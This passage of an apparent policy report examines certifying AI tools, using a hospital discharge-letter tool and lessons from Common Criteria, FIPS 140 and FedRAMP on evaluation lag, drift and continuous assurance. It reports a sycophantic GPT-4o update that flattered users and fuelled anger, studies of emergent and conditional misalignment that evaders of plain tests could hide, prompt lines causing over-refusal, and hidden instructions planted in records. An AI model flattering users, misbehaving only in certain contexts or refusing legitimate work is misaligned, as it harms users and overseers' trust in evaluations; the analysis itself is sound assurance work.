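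There are three ways to get better evidence. Laboratories could publish the flaws they find and suppliers then fix, which would measure a benefit that is now hidden. Governments could choose at random which of several similar products to evaluate first, then have independent experts attack all of them. Researchers could also submit products with known flaws to Common Criteria laboratories, much as Rahaman and colleagues did to test scanners.

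### Lessons for AI models

The conditions in a certificate for the letter tool would matter as much as they did for Windows. Suppose the supplier assumed that all text in a patient's record is trustworthy. Hospitals receive letters and messages from outside, and someone could hide an instruction to the model in one. If the evaluators accepted the assumption, they would not test for hidden instructions, just as the camera's evaluators probably did not test its network connection. Hospitals should check such assumptions against their own practice before they rely on the certificate.

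Protection profiles would suit AI tools for a defined job. Hospitals and family doctors could agree on a profile for discharge letters that includes both a limit on dangerous omissions and a comparison with doctors' average scores. Every supplier would then face the same requirements, whereas without a profile a supplier could pick whichever requirement its tool passes.

A general-purpose model is much harder to evaluate than a security chip. The chip has a short list of functions and readable source code, whereas the model accepts almost any request and has billions of parameters that nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program. The parts of the letter tool outside the model, such as its drug-list checker and its permissions, are closer to a security chip, and evaluators could examine them in the same way.

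Repeating an evaluation is less reassuring than it seems. If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of catching the EUCLEAK flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is:

0.9^80 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 4,600

The evaluations were probably not independent, because the laboratories examined the same library with similar methods. Assessors of AI models who all use the same public benchmarks would also miss the same kinds of faults. A regulator could test the assessors by giving them a letter tool with planted faults, such as dropping a drug from every hundredth letter, and seeing who passes it.

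AI products will also share components, as security chips do. In a later analysis of ROCA, Janovsky and colleagues used their program to link 16 certificates directly to the flaw, and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Estonia's identity cards contained the faulty library, but the government found out only in September 2017, shortly before an election in which citizens could vote online with the cards. An Austrian company had sent European governments a warning in June, but the warning named two other products, whose certificates led to a different chip from Estonia's. To see that Estonia's cards were affected, even a careful reader would have had to realise that the two chips shared a library.

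GPT-4o or its successor may likewise be built into hundreds of certified tools with different brand names. If each certificate lists the exact model release, a hospital that hears about a fault in one release can immediately check whether its own tool uses that release.

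## How far does evaluation lag behind the product?

A certificate that names an exact model release is useful mainly to people who run that release. Evaluation lag is the time between a version's release and the end of its assessment. If the lag is long enough, the supplier will already be shipping a newer version when the assessor issues the certificate.

### What federal buyers found in 2006

*Information Assurance* (2006) is a review of the American Common Criteria programme by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed 24 agencies, 18 of which had bought evaluated products. Ten of the 18 said that products on the official list were not the latest versions, and seven said that products they needed were missing from it. Fifteen also reported benefits, such as help choosing what to buy.

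Estimates of the delay differ partly because people start the clock at different points. Laboratories count from signing the contract to finishing their tests. Suppliers count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, which includes about six months of preparing documents. GAO charted the laboratories' figures for EAL2 to EAL4 on scales that run up to 25 months and $350,000. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of university lecture slides, gives these ranges:

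| Assurance level | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | 4 to 6 months | $100,000 to $170,000 |
| EAL4 | 1 to 2 years | $300,000 to $750,000 |

The times fit GAO's range, but the highest cost is more than double GAO's top figure. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), Daniel Kent, an engineering director at the network equipment maker Cisco, said that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months and should take no more than six. He said products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

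Staff shortages threatened to make the delay worse. The number of products in evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006, but in one year the programme lost about ten of its validators, the officials who check the laboratories' work. Training a new validator took 12 to 24 months.

The programme did not measure its effectiveness, so nobody could say whether the extra security was worth the wait. Its officials told GAO that nearly every evaluated product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. This is some evidence of the hidden benefit that defenders of evaluation point to. But suppliers could drop a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and confidentiality agreements kept the programme from collecting the laboratories' records.

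GAO recommended that the programme consider collecting and publishing summary figures on flaws and fixes. In 2007 the Defense Department explained that the programme's staff were busy redesigning their oversight of evaluations and setting up fees to pay for it. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### A certificate for products under attack

The same programme still relied on outdated evidence in 2024. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) examines its approval of two products from the software company Ivanti. Connect Secure lets staff reach their organisation's network from elsewhere, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices can join the network. The approval went as follows:

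- On 5 and 6 October 2023, the laboratory searched public records for known flaws in the products. It finished its evaluation reports on 15 December.
- On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws, which attackers were exploiting. It disclosed two more by 1 February.
- On 6 February, the laboratory searched again and did some retesting with Ivanti's patches installed.
- On 8 February, Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw. That day and on 14 February it released replacement patches, because the attacks were continuing.
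- On 23 February, NIAP certified both products.

NIAP's officials did not know about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches, and their procedure did not require them to check. The laboratory's last search was only 17 days old. Shortening the evaluation by a few months would not have prevented this error, but a new search on the day of approval probably would have. NIAP has since agreed to search again before it lists a product.

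Withdrawing the approval took much longer. The inspectors told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, and both products were still on the list at the end of July 2025. Officials said they had no policy that let them remove a product, although the programme's manual says the director will withdraw a certificate when a product clearly no longer meets the criteria. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in February 2024 but left two newer versions certified in June 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General asked it to remove those too.

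### The queue for cryptographic modules

Suppliers of cryptographic modules wait in a separate queue for NIST's FIPS 140 review. In 2024 NIST responded to a long backlog by issuing interim certificates, which required a lighter review and were valid for a shorter time than usual. The certificates under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, expired in September 2026. A shared deadline like this encourages many suppliers to apply for replacements at about the same time.

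On 30 November 2026, NIST had 181 modules in process and published details of 172, all under the newer FIPS 140-3. Of those 172, only 13 were waiting for a review to begin, 69 were under review, and 71 were at the stage where the laboratory and NIST's reviewers settle the reviewers' comments. Nine of the 13 waiting modules had entered that stage in the previous five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been there since 2025.

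NIST's *Modules In Process* explains who has to act at each stage. By its definitions, the laboratories had to act next on 65 of the 172 modules, either by answering comments or by correcting a submission before review. The list gives only the date each module entered its current stage, so it doesn't show each module's total wait.

### A module that its successor overtook

The makers of the programming language Go seek certificates for the cryptographic module in its built-in encryption library. Geomys, the company leading this work, published regular updates on two versions of the module, v1.0.0 and v1.26.0. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a log of NIST's queue, records when each stage began.

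| Date | v1.0.0 | v1.26.0 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ships with Go 1.24 | |
| May 2025 | Enters NIST's queue | |
| December 2025 | Review begins | |
| February 2026 | | Ships with Go 1.26 |
| April 2026 | Receives its certificate | Enters NIST's queue |
| Mid-November 2026 | | Laboratory and NIST still settling comments |

NIST's *Certificate #5247* dates the approval of v1.0.0 to 27 April 2026, more than 14 months after the module shipped and 342 days after it appeared in the queue. The module waited 200 of those days for a review to begin, then spent 116 days under review. The laboratory and NIST settled the comments in less than four weeks.

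In Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), the laboratory explained that modules often stay in review for a while before anyone sends comments, so some of the 69 modules under review in November may have been waiting too.

During the wait, NIST also clarified its requirements for one of the module's self-tests, and Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 October update* (2025) announced an amended v1.0.0 to comply.

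The newer version was delayed before it reached the queue. In its *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025), Geomys expected to submit it in January. It first needed a separate certificate for its source of randomness, which the module uses to generate unpredictable keys. Geomys reported that the queue for those certificates had once been quick but now took up to three months. NIST then asked for justification that might require data the laboratory had never told Geomys to collect. The newer version entered the main queue on 22 April, five days before v1.0.0 left it.

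After joining the queue, v1.26.0 waited 87 days for its review to begin, compared with 200 for v1.0.0. Google's Knuckle module, which sec-certs also tracked, joined the queue in January 2026 and waited 168 days. Three modules are too few to establish a trend, but these waits are consistent with NIST's November list, which showed few modules waiting for a review to begin. By mid-November, settling the comments on v1.26.0 had already taken about three months, much longer than it took for v1.0.0.

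### How much of a version's life a certificate covers

Suppose assessment starts when a version is released and takes L months, and the version stays current for T months. The share of its current life during which it has a certificate is:

coverage = (T − L) / T if L is less than T, and 0 otherwise

For Go's v1.0.0, T is about 12 months, from the release of Go 1.24 to the release of Go 1.26, and L is about 14 months. Its coverage is zero because the certificate arrived two months after the newer module shipped. If the review had begun the day v1.0.0 entered the queue, L would have been about eight months and the coverage about a third. For v1.26.0, L is already at least nine months, so its coverage will be at most a quarter if its successor ships a year after it did.

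OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model in the Groningen letter tool, in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. That makes T about 15 months, a generous estimate because OpenAI also revised GPT-4o during that time. An assessment as slow as Go's would have covered only the last month of that period. The table shows the coverage for three lags.

| How long the version stays current | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 14-month lag |
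|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (a model that is soon replaced) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months (Go v1.0.0) | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 15 months (GPT-4o until GPT-5) | 80% | 60% | 7% |
| 60 months (a device with a long life) | 95% | 90% | 77% |

A certificate can still be useful with zero coverage. The certificate for v1.0.0 is valid until April 2031, and Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) confirms that later releases of Go still include the certified module. A programmer can therefore update the rest of Go and keep the certified cryptography. But if a hospital uses a model that runs on a supplier's computers, it can use an old release only until the supplier withdraws it, so a late certificate could describe a release that is no longer available.

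For an AI product, testing alone can take up most of this time. Testing a limit of 1 dangerous mistake in 1,000 letters requires three weeks of Groningen discharges, which leaves up to 88% coverage if a model stays current for 26 weeks. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 28 weeks of discharges, which leaves no coverage because the model is out of date before testing ends.

Testers could use old patient records to avoid waiting for new discharges, but twenty clinicians working 35 hours a week would still need about 14 weeks to do the 10,000 hours of reading. Those 14 weeks cut coverage to about 45%, not counting the time needed to review the results.

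### What people use during the lag

Many buyers stay with an old certified version, as agencies told GAO in 2006. They know what assessors examined but don't get later improvements. In Go's case, v1.26.0 added a signature method designed to resist quantum computers and what Geomys calls "various safety and performance improvements".

Other people run the new version without a certificate. Go lets programmers choose between the latest certified module and the one in NIST's queue. According to The Go Blog, some regulated environments accept modules in the queue. Users wait less this way, but they rely on the laboratory's work before NIST has checked it, and NIST warns that a place in the queue does not guarantee a certificate.

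A buyer can also ask for an exception. The American policy that GAO describes required evaluated products for national security systems but let agencies defer compliance, case by case, when those products did not include the most current technology. Rare exceptions are sensible, but if evaluation usually lags behind the product, most buyers will qualify for one and the requirement will have little effect.

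### Security fixes that have to wait

Fixing a flaw creates a new, uncertified version. If a customer may run only certified versions, the supplier has to delay the fix or get the new version approved first. Meanwhile the customer keeps running the flawed version, and attackers may learn about the flaw from the public announcement or by comparing the old code with the new.

In the Ivanti case, the laboratory had retested the products with the first set of patches, which Ivanti began to replace two days later. Customers who used only the tested software would have had patches that attackers were already bypassing. The American cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed in March 2024 that attackers had used the Ivanti flaws to break into two of its own systems.

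The harm from a flaw that attackers are already using is much more certain than the harm from a new fault that a hurried fix might introduce, though that risk is a reasonable argument for caution. Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance* allows for extra validations outside the normal yearly cycle if someone finds a security problem in the module. This gets a corrected version into the validation queue sooner but doesn't shorten the wait once it is there.

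The letter tool could have the same problem even without an attacker. Suppose it leaves out a blood thinner in 1 of every 1,000 letters, and the supplier can fix this by adding a line to the prompt. If the hospital had to wait 14 months for a new certificate, the tool would produce about 65 letters with this omission at Groningen's volume.

The supplier should still test the new line before using it, because an added instruction can make a model refuse legitimate requests. A few days of testing could reveal a large problem of that kind, and the full assessment could follow while the hospital used the corrected tool.

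### Attempts to shorten the lag

Faster tests don't help much when the delay is in the review. FIPS 140 already automates its algorithm tests. Software gives the module a large set of inputs and compares the outputs with known correct answers. By February 2026, v1.26.0 had an algorithm certificate listing 3,366 rows of results, but nine months later NIST had not finished reviewing the module as a whole.

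Automated tests also find only faults that produce a wrong answer. The chips affected by ROCA produced RSA keys that worked normally, so a test that only checked whether the keys worked would have passed the chips.

Narrower requirements save time because they cover less of the product. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, Ivanti sold Connect Secure as a virtual private network, which gives staff a secure connection from outside, but had it evaluated only as a general network device. The evaluation therefore didn't test the feature customers were buying it for. More than 97% of the products listed as virtual private networks had passed the requirements for that type of product, so the gap was unusual. In February 2025, NIAP changed its rules to make suppliers include a product's core feature in the evaluation.

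The Go module's certificate has a similar gap. It states that it gives no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys the module generates, and weak keys were the problem in ROCA. The newer version has its own assessed source of randomness, which Geomys describes as "virtually required" for modules submitted from 2026. The stricter requirement addresses an important weakness but also contributed to the delay before v1.26.0 could enter the queue.

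More reviewers would have helped v1.0.0, which spent most of its time in the queue waiting for a review to begin. They would help less with the 65 modules that were waiting for laboratories in November 2026. New reviewers also take time to train and cost money. NIST now charges a fee for many submissions, which adds to small suppliers' costs, and doesn't process those submissions until the fee arrives.

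The interim certificates of 2024 reduced the amount of review rather than adding reviewers. Their shorter validity limits how long customers depend on the lighter check, but it also means suppliers return sooner for another certificate, which adds to the later workload.

Suppliers can also start the assessment before release. One supplier in the GAO review did this so that customers could get a certified product sooner. If an assessment takes six months, starting it four months before release cuts the lag to two months. A model that stays current for six months could then be certified for four of them instead of none. But the assessors must examine the same version that customers will receive, which AISI could not properly do with GPT-5.5.

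## What is a certificate worth once the product or its use changes?

Even a certificate issued on release day covers only one version of a product, set up in one way, for one use. Scope drift occurs when the product, or the way people use it, gradually departs from what the assessor examined. For a product built on a general-purpose model, drift has four main causes, and no single organisation can see them all.

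| Cause of drift | Example for the letter tool | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates or replaces the model | A newer model takes over from GPT-4o | The vendor, and Epic if it tracks the exact version |
| The supplier or buyer changes the instructions, tools or training | Epic adds a line to the prompt | Epic, and the hospital if Epic tells it |
| The data or the users shift | The hospital opens a ward for a new group of patients | The hospital |
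| Staff use the product for new tasks | Doctors copy drafts into insurance reports | The doctors, and perhaps nobody else |

Epic would normally hold the certificate because it supplies the tool. It knows when it edits the prompt, but it learns about a new ward or a new habit among doctors only if the hospital reports it. The hospital can study its own patients and staff, but it may not notice an edit to the prompt because the prompt is Epic's trade secret. Rules can partly fix this by requiring disclosure. For example, FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for American agencies, requires suppliers to give notice of significant changes.

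### How security schemes treat a changed product

The Orange Book programme had a procedure for changed products by 1989. Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues (1995), in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document Version 2*, explain why it was necessary. A new version of a rated product had no rating, and the NSA could not evaluate every release again. The agency therefore moved most of the work to the supplier:

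1. During the original evaluation, the supplier writes a plan for managing changes, and the evaluators approve it.
2. The NSA trains some of the supplier's staff as security analysts. They review the analysis of every change and have the authority to reject it.
3. For each release that needs a rating, the analysts repeat the relevant tests and write a report arguing that the product still meets the requirements.
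4. A board of senior reviewers examines the report, and the NSA decides whether to extend the rating.

The analysts also had to consider changes in combination, because one acceptable change can remove a condition that another relies on. Nobody had an objective measure of how much change was too much, so the NSA kept the right to demand a new evaluation. It always required one when another company bought the product, because it had no other way to judge whether the new owner understood the system. By that standard, Epic could hardly maintain a rating that depended on GPT-4o, because OpenAI trained the model.

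Common Criteria has a similar procedure. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, the developer describes each change and identifies the original evidence it affects. The national scheme then decides whether the change is minor or major. For a minor change, the scheme adds the new version to the existing certificate, usually without new laboratory tests. It can generally do this for up to two years after certification. For a major change, a laboratory evaluates the new version but reuses old results for the unchanged parts. A 2024 edition has replaced this one. The Swedish scheme follows the new edition and still offers both routes, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

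CCDB acknowledges that no fixed method distinguishes minor changes from major ones. A change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects, and a bug fix may be either minor or major. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, which runs the Japanese scheme, therefore tells developers to compare each new version with the first certified version as well as the previous one.

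Maintenance covers changes to the product but not new methods of attack. To account for new attacks, the certificate holder can request a re-assessment of the unchanged product. If the product does worse than before and the holder keeps the report private, the scheme archives the certificate. If the holder publishes the report, the certificate stays valid, but buyers can see the product's lower resistance to attack.

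FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, is stricter about what a certificate covers. In NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), the institute explains that a patched module is no longer the validated one, because nobody has tested the new code. It still strongly recommends installing security patches and revalidating the module quickly afterwards. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sets out several routes for doing this:

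- If a change does not affect security, a laboratory confirms this and tests the requirements that the change touches.
- If security changes stay below 30% in each of several categories, such as security services and self-tests, the laboratory also runs a standard set of regression tests, which check that old functions still work. Changing 2 of 10 security services counts as 20%.
- If the supplier is fixing a publicly listed vulnerability, the module gets a faster route, but the laboratory must confirm that the supplier changed nothing unrelated. The flawed version normally loses its validation.
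- If the changes are larger, the supplier needs a full new validation.

In all three schemes, someone works out which parts of the product a change can affect, and evaluators can then concentrate on those. This saves a lot of work when engineers can trace how the parts connect. If the code that draws a menu has no connection to the code that generates keys, a new menu doesn't require retesting key generation.

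### Can anyone trace a change through a neural network?

Because a language model uses largely the same parameters to summarise a hospital stay, write software and answer a medical question, it doesn't divide into parts in this way. Further training on one of these tasks can affect the others. A change to the prompt can also have wide effects, because the prompt precedes every request. In tests by Lei and colleagues, one added line helped Llama-3.3 stay within its purpose but made other models reject many legitimate questions.

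The clearest evidence that training can have such effects comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a broad range of questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly.

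*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and found that the effect did not depend on code. The researchers fine-tuned models on incorrect answers to sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set caused significant misalignment, more than the insecure code did. Subtly incorrect answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously incorrect ones.

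Further training might also change a model regardless of what the training data contains. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) controlled for this by fine-tuning one copy of each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two from the Qwen family) on insecure code and another on secure code. The researchers then asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

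For the Qwen models, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A rule like the 30% limit in FIPS 140 would be a poor guide here, because the change was tiny by parameter count yet affected answers to questions unrelated to code.

These experiments used deliberately bad training data, whereas a hospital might train a model on its best letters, so they don't show that every fine-tuned model becomes misaligned. But ordinary letters also contain mistakes, as the London trial found, and the incorrect-advice experiments suggest that subtle errors in training data are no safer than obvious ones. These studies don't show how many such errors a training set can safely contain.

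A supplier who skips the analysis and only retests the model after training could miss bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misalignment instead of removing it, so that it appears only in certain contexts. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with other data in varying proportions, then tested it with and without coding-related text before the question. Code templates produced the highest rates of misalignment, and a note about a Python programmer produced a more moderate increase. An evaluator who asked only the plain questions could have passed a model that misbehaved in coding contexts like those in its training data.

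Some evidence suggests that researchers may eventually be able to predict these effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and used the recordings to predict alignment scores on the same questions after the training. They also found that the training shifted internal activity in similar ways for the training and test questions. A supplier might one day use such measurements to decide which behaviours to retest first.

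That would still fall short of an impact analysis in the Common Criteria sense. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores on questions they had already chosen, whereas an impact analysis has to rule out effects on everything nobody plans to retest. For now, the cautious approach is to treat the whole model as one part and any change to it as major.

The analysis still works for the rest of the product. If the letter tool's permissions let it read only one patient's record, a new model cannot open another patient's. The program that compares drugs with the prescribing record works the same way whichever model wrote the list, though testers would need to check that it catches the new model's typical errors. If a certificate separated claims about the ordinary software from claims about the model, more of it would therefore stay valid when the model changed.

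### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

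OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Orange Book's analysts had to look for this kind of interaction, but OpenAI's staff could not find it by reading a design document.

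The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

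The update did not reach every product built on GPT-4o. Developers can request a model by a dated name, which always refers to the same version, or by an alias, which the vendor can point to a new version at any time. According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest referred to whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using, so products that used it were exposed to the update. Another alias, gpt-4o, still pointed to a version from August 2024, according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. The Groningen tool ran on Azure, where Microsoft keeps a released version's parameters fixed, so the update probably never reached it.

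A month earlier, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had called the alias risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed another such alias, chat-latest, to a new version, while recommending its GPT-6 models for commercial products. If a certificate names only an alias, the vendor can change which model the name refers to without the supplier or the hospital doing anything.

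### Fixing a model version by contract

A buyer can require the supplier to use one dated version of the model. For the letter tool, the hospital would need this promise from Epic, and Epic would need to choose a dated version from Microsoft. According to OpenAI, a dated version keeps performance and behaviour consistent. The prompt, filters, connected tools and records the model reads can still change, so the contract has to cover those changes separately.

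Vendors also withdraw old versions. The table measures each version's life from the date in its name to its shutdown, including shutdowns that vendors have announced but not yet carried out.

| Seller | Usual minimum notice | Version | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 29 months |
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-5, August 2025 | 16 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months |
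| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 months |

The notice periods are not firm guarantees. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. In some cases, OpenAI's customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.5 as ending in January 2027, on 60 days' notice.

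Microsoft sets each model's retirement date 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. If certification took 14 months, as it did for Go's module, the hospital could use the certified version for only about four months. Microsoft typically makes the replacement available for testing about 90 days before the old model retires. At Groningen's volume, the hospital could collect enough letters in that time to test for a limit of 1 dangerous mistake in 1,000, but not nearly enough for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

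When Microsoft retires a model, it moves many customers to the replacement by default. On 31 March 2026, it retired two versions of GPT-4o and upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can switch off automatic upgrades, but their product then stops working when Microsoft retires the old model. For a certified medical tool, a clear failure may be safer than an unnoticed change to a model that nobody has tested for the approved use, provided doctors are ready to write the letters themselves.

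A replacement model may not accept the old configuration. The Groningen tool ran at temperature 0, but Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set the temperature to any value other than the default. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's programming interface removed the setting. If Epic moved the tool to one of these models, it could not keep the configuration in the certificate.

Staying on an old version also has drawbacks. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted far more legitimate requests than GPT-4o mini, so a product that stayed on the older model could miss a large improvement. A frozen version keeps its faults too. The supplier can try to work around them with a new prompt or filter, but that changes the configuration and requires more testing. OpenAI was able to withdraw its faulty update within days because it controlled which version everyone in ChatGPT was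 using.

For a hospital, fixing the version is usually worth these drawbacks, as long as the contract uses it to schedule changes, not to avoid them. The supplier should test each replacement while the old version still runs. To keep the work manageable, it could keep a standard set of 299 patient records and run both versions on all of them. If two clinicians spent ten minutes each on every new draft, the review would take about 100 hours and could show that dangerous mistakes occur in fewer than 1 letter in 100. If Epic also changed the prompt every month, repeating the check each time would take about 1,200 hours a year.

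### When people change how they use the product

People can find new uses for a model even if its version is fixed. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. That use made sycophancy more dangerous, because a model that agrees with everything can do more harm to someone in distress than to someone writing an advertisement. OpenAI had direct access to usage data but had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

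ChatGPT is a public product with no single approved use, so this is only indirect evidence about staff who use approved tools at work. Duke University's records for its Scout tool are more relevant because they include requests that came close to clinical judgement. Some of those requests may have been appropriate. The published figure is also a total for 11 months, so it can't show whether such requests became more common as staff got used to the tool.

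A hospital could measure drift by taking a random sample of requests in the first month and another a year later, then checking whether each request falls within the approved use. Surveys would help with uses that leave no record. For example, the letter tool has a fixed prompt and so receives no unusual requests, but doctors can still copy a draft into an insurance report or a referral to another specialist, and the logs would show only a discharge letter.

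Doctors may also review the drafts less carefully as they come to trust them. The Groningen claim requires clinicians to review and edit every draft, so less careful review would undermine the certificate even if the model drafted only discharge letters. A hospital can monitor this by recording how long each draft stays open and how often doctors sign drafts unchanged. A higher share of unchanged drafts might also mean that the drafts have improved, so someone would have to read a sample to determine the cause.

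### The letter tool over one year

Suppose the letter tool ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with Azure's automatic upgrades switched on, and an assessor certified it in April 2025 using the claim drafted for Groningen. The events involving OpenAI and Microsoft in this table are real, and the others are invented.

| Date | Change | Does the certificate still describe the tool in use? |
|---|---|---|
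| April 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdraws the update | Yes, because the tool uses a dated version |
| July 2025 | Epic adds a line to the prompt asking for drugs that doctors have stopped | No, because the configuration is different |
| October 2025 | The hospital opens a ward for patients with much longer stays | The wording still covers these patients, but the test did not include any like them |
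| January 2026 | Doctors copy drafts into insurance reports and sign many letters unread | No, because both the use and the conditions are different |
| 31 March 2026 | Microsoft replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 | No, because the model is different |

In July, Epic adds one line to the prompt, and the certificate no longer describes the tool in use, although its statement about April 2025 remains true. The new line may well improve the letters. Epic could test the tool on the standard set of records again and ask the assessor to amend the certificate, or it could agree on the tests beforehand, much as the FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device.

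The new ward is a harder case because the software hasn't changed and the certificate's wording still seems to apply. Patients with long stays have longer records, and the model may leave out more of what those records contain. The hospital should test the tool on these patients' records before using it on that ward. If the certificate had stated the lengths of stay covered by the original test, staff would have known they were going beyond them.

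In January, Epic cannot know about the insurance reports or the unread letters. The EU's AI Act can also treat a company as a system's provider if the company gives the system a new high-risk purpose. The hospital could restore the certificate's conditions without changing the tool, by telling doctors to stop copying drafts and by checking that they read the letters.

The move to GPT-5.1 requires retesting every claim about the letters themselves, including any that Epic retested in July. An assessor could keep the findings about permissions if the permissions software stayed the same. If Epic had switched off automatic upgrades, the tool would have stopped working on 31 March, and the hospital would have known at once that the certified version was no longer available.

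## Can continuous assurance replace approval at one point in time?

The letter tool's certificate went out of date several times in one year, and some of the changes responsible would have gone unnoticed until someone checked for them. Continuous assurance is meant to catch such changes early by making approval depend on evidence gathered during use. American government agencies buy cloud services, including ChatGPT, through a programme that is moving to this approach.

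### The parts of a continuous scheme

| Part | Purpose | Example for the letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Measurable signs that the product still meets its requirements | The share of drug lists with a wrong drug or dose |
| Automatic evidence | Frequent measurement without an assessor's visit | A program compares every list with the prescribing record |
| Thresholds | Values, fixed in advance, that oblige someone to act | More than 1 wrong list in 100 during any week |
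| Notice of changes | Warning that old evidence may no longer apply | Epic tells the hospital before it edits the prompt |
| Periodic re-testing | Deeper checks that software cannot do | Clinicians grade 299 fresh drafts twice a year |
| Power to suspend | A way to stop use when the evidence is bad | The medical director can switch the tool off |

Without a threshold, the hospital could watch the error rate rise all year without having to act. Indicators are the hardest part to get right because the easiest things to measure are often not the most important. A program can check every minute that the tool is online, but it can't detect whether a letter left out something the family doctor needed to know.

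### How FedRAMP approved cloud services before 2025

In 2011, the Obama administration told federal agencies to move to cloud services and created FedRAMP so that each agency would not have to vet the same service separately. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. For many services, the provider hired an outside assessor, one agency reviewed the results and authorized the service for its own use, and FedRAMP then reviewed the whole package. Other agencies could reuse the result.

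In late 2024, final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025), and only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. By June 2025, FedRAMP was reporting 30 days or less from submission to authorization. That figure excludes the time a provider spends on preparation and assessment before submitting. Providers' costs are harder to establish, and FedRAMP began consulting on how to report assessment costs only in January 2026.

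Changes to an approved service also took time. Under the older procedure in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the provider met the agency official responsible for the authorization and presented a security impact analysis. Unless they agreed that the change was routine, the provider then had to write a formal request and begin engaging an assessor. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that every significant change used to require 30 days' notice.

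### How the 20x process works

GSA announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Providers used to describe their security in long documents. Under 20x they have to show, largely through automated checks, that they meet a list of Key Security Indicators. The indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include limiting each user or device to the resources it needs and continually testing the provider's ability to recover from incidents.

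The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to repeat the checks on their machines at least every three or seven days, depending on the level of approval. Providers had to check everything else, such as staff procedures, every three months. If a check failed or didn't run, the provider had to treat that as a security vulnerability.

Outside assessors still have a role, but they mainly examine whether the provider's checks work. The pilot rules barred them from relying on screenshots, which show a system at only one moment. The rules also barred them from recommending for or against approval, because FedRAMP makes that decision itself. Under the permanent rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, a provider seeking approval at the middle level, Class C, needs at least two automated methods for each indicator. It must also have validated its application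 package within the previous seven days and completed an independent assessment within the previous three months. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a new assessment every year, so 20x adds continuous evidence to periodic assessment but does not replace it.

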